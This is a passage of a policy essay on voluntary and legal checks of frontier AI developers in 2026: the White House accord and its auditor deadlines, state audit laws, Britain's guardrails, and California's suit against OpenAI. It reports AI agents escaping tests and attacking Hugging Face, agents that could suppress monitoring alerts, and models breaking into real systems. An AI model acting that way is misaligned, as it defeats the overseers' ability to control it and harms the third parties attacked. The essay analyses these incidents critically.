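This structure is sensible, and the board committee is its best feature because directors can give orders to managers, which no outside evaluator can do. The committee's job includes making sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

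The companies agreed to let "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether their controls are "operating as intended". The weakness of this test is that each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company set its monitor to read one in ten of its agents' transcripts, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the monitor was operating as intended, even though nine-tenths of the agents' work went unread. An evaluator who asked whether the monitor was good enough would reach a different conclusion.

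None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. According to ITPro, OpenAI counts its agreements with four outside assessors towards its commitments under the accord and has promised some public reporting. But a company could apparently also meet its commitments by showing its auditor's findings only to its own directors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, but the administration prefers not to for now. The vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

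Five days after the signing, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Nothing the White House had released by then gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

### The deadlines of December 3

The task force did follow up. On December 3 it met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which sets two deadlines:

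- By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor reporter's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right, within limits. On January 1, anyone can ask Meta to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Nobody could have asked such a specific question about the agreement in September.

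The order of the deadlines is odd, though. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have nothing to audit against for their first weeks. They could help the companies write the standards, but then they would later be checking their own work. If each company writes its own standards, all six could also pass their audits while meeting different requirements. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the end of January, which gives an auditor hired on the last day of December one month to investigate.

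The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that hasn't yet looked at any logs.

### Audits by law

Some American states have moved from relying on companies' promises to imposing legal duties. Illinois requires safety audits under SB 315. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditors, and Crowell & Moring describes the result as a validation process for them.

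These laws deal with different weaknesses of the accord. A developer that expects a bad result can't call off an audit required by law. Validation helps with the choice of auditor, because a company's customers can't easily tell a good AI auditor from a poor one. Neither measure stops a release without a further rule about what happens when an audit goes badly.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, like the accord, covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. If it passed, much of what six companies have promised could become compulsory for them and for others.

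OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations the blueprint lists are a sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. Before legislators can sensibly require a company to pass an audit, for example, somebody has to decide what counts as passing and find people who can judge it. The accord's auditors will face the same problem in January.

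The federal government also objects to the states acting on their own. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". The complaint is reasonable, since a developer that needs a different audit for each state will spend a lot on paperwork. The obvious solution is one federal law, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

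The European Union chose binding law from the start, the AI Act, and accompanied it with a code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that breaks the law answers to the authorities that enforce it. An outside evaluator's report may be important evidence, but the evaluator doesn't decide the case.

### Britain's offer

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wants urgent international agreement:

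1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is close to a full definition of human control, and it's unusual for a head of government to include the ability to notice a fault as well as the ability to intervene. The third gives the experts a right to check a model but not to stop its release. A developer could give them access, read their warning and release the model the same day without violating any of the four guardrails.

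Burnham offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, and offered other countries its expertise. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. If the standards are good, they could supply what the American auditors lack.

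Burnham's government is more willing to impose duties on the likely victims of an attack than on the developers whose AI agents might carry it out. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would introduce tougher fines for those that neglect security. Burnham asks developers to be transparent and responsible.

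### Whether anyone outside can stop a release

The next table answers the five questions for the voluntary arrangements. For comparison, it includes the British regulator that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants and the lawsuit California brought against OpenAI in November. "Not stated" means the same as in the earlier table of company principles.

| Arrangement | Who must undergo evaluation | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Who reads the result | What follows from a bad one |
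|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that volunteered | Not stated | Security of their AI systems | Not stated | None stated |
| Federal order, June 2026 | Developers that opt in | The government reviews the model itself | Models with strong cyber abilities, before release | National security agencies | The government can't block the release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six signatories, by promise | The company | Whether controls operate as intended | The company's internal team and board committee | The committee sees that the company fixes the fault; no penalty |
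| British offer, November 2026 | Developers that accept | AISI does the work | Their models | Not stated | None stated |
| Joint Committee's proposed regulator | Developers, by law | The regulator can test systems itself | AI systems, including before launch | The regulator | It could forbid the launch or order a withdrawal |
| California's suit | OpenAI, as a defendant | A court hears both sides | What OpenAI did and told the public | The judge and, for the most part, the public | Court orders and payments, if California wins |

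No independent evaluator now working with the frontier developers can stop a release. AISI could test Mythos Preview but could not block it. METR works inside Anthropic and Apollo inside OpenAI, but both companies kept the final decision. The only body in the table that could stop a model before its launch is a British regulator that has not been created.

An evaluator could gain something like a veto if customers agreed to act on its findings. A government could refuse to buy any model without a certificate, for example, or a bank could require one in its contracts. The developer could still release an uncertified model, but it would lose those customers. This pressure wouldn't affect a model that the developer uses only for its own research, because that model has no customers.

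### What a court can do afterwards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The state claims in its suit that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could plausibly answer that it runs the tests to find out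 how dangerous a model is, and that the public would be worse off without them. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI could have run the same tests safely.

Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

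California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named OpenAI companies would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for either. If it counted one violation for each of a million people misled by a statement, each company would owe $2.5 billion. The other remedies could matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and court orders forcing it to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI couldn't rewrite those orders itself, as it can its own safety framework.

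A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that evaluators can't get. None of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's Slack, but parties to an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal messages and question witnesses under oath. If the case goes that far, the evidence may show who at OpenAI understood the danger and had the authority to act on it.

Courts are slow, however. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A judge can also act only on harm that has happened or that someone can show is likely. A lawsuit may be good enough after a break-in at a software company, but it would be of little use after a loss of control that people couldn't reverse.

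OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems too. But similar incidents at other companies don't excuse OpenAI, and his objection sounds more like an argument for a rule that binds every developer.

The lawsuit may also make companies less open, because their lawyers will have seen OpenAI's own disclosures used against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, voluntary promises will be more binding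 than they appear, because a company that announces an independent audit and doesn't have one could be sued.

### Whether to rely on promises or on duties

Voluntary checks are quick to arrange. The companies signed the accord at a White House lunch and are due to have auditors 93 days later. Few legislatures could act that fast. The details of a voluntary check are also easier to change than those of a law when a new kind of model makes an old test useless.

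Another reason to start with the companies is their expertise. Few officials know how to tell whether a monitor for AI agents works well. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models together with the industry. Secrecy is also a reason, because a developer may show an unreleased model to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and can't punish the company, but not to a prosecutor.

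The accord's promises apply only to the companies that signed it. Microsoft, which trains its own models, didn't sign, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba. Crowell & Moring notes that the text is worded as if it applied to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, a far larger group than the six that signed.

Companies also face weak consequences for breaking their promises. Suppose a company could gain $100 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing a model a month early, and the authorities would catch it half the time. A fine would then deter the company only if it exceeded $200 million, which at $2,500 per violation would take 80,000 violations. A voluntary accord carries no fine, so the company would weigh the $100 million against its reputation and its conscience. These figures are invented, but a month's lead is plainly worth a great deal to companies of this size.

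A legal duty would also put competitors on equal terms. OpenAI says that pausing its training in September hurt it competitively, and Anthropic gave up its old pledge to pause partly because its rivals hadn't made one. If every developer has to wait for the same evaluation, the careful ones lose much less by waiting. Developers can't easily arrange this among themselves because of antitrust law. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies face much less antitrust risk when they are all obeying the same law.

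Legislators can impose some useful duties before the science is settled. A law could require every frontier developer to have an outside evaluator, to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, and to publish the evaluator's main conclusions along with its own response. An official could check all three without technical expertise in AI. A power to block releases is harder to design, since the regulator would have to say which test results justify a block, and a clean test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The power could first apply to clear cases, such as a developer that refuses to let anyone test its model or has left open a known way around its monitors.
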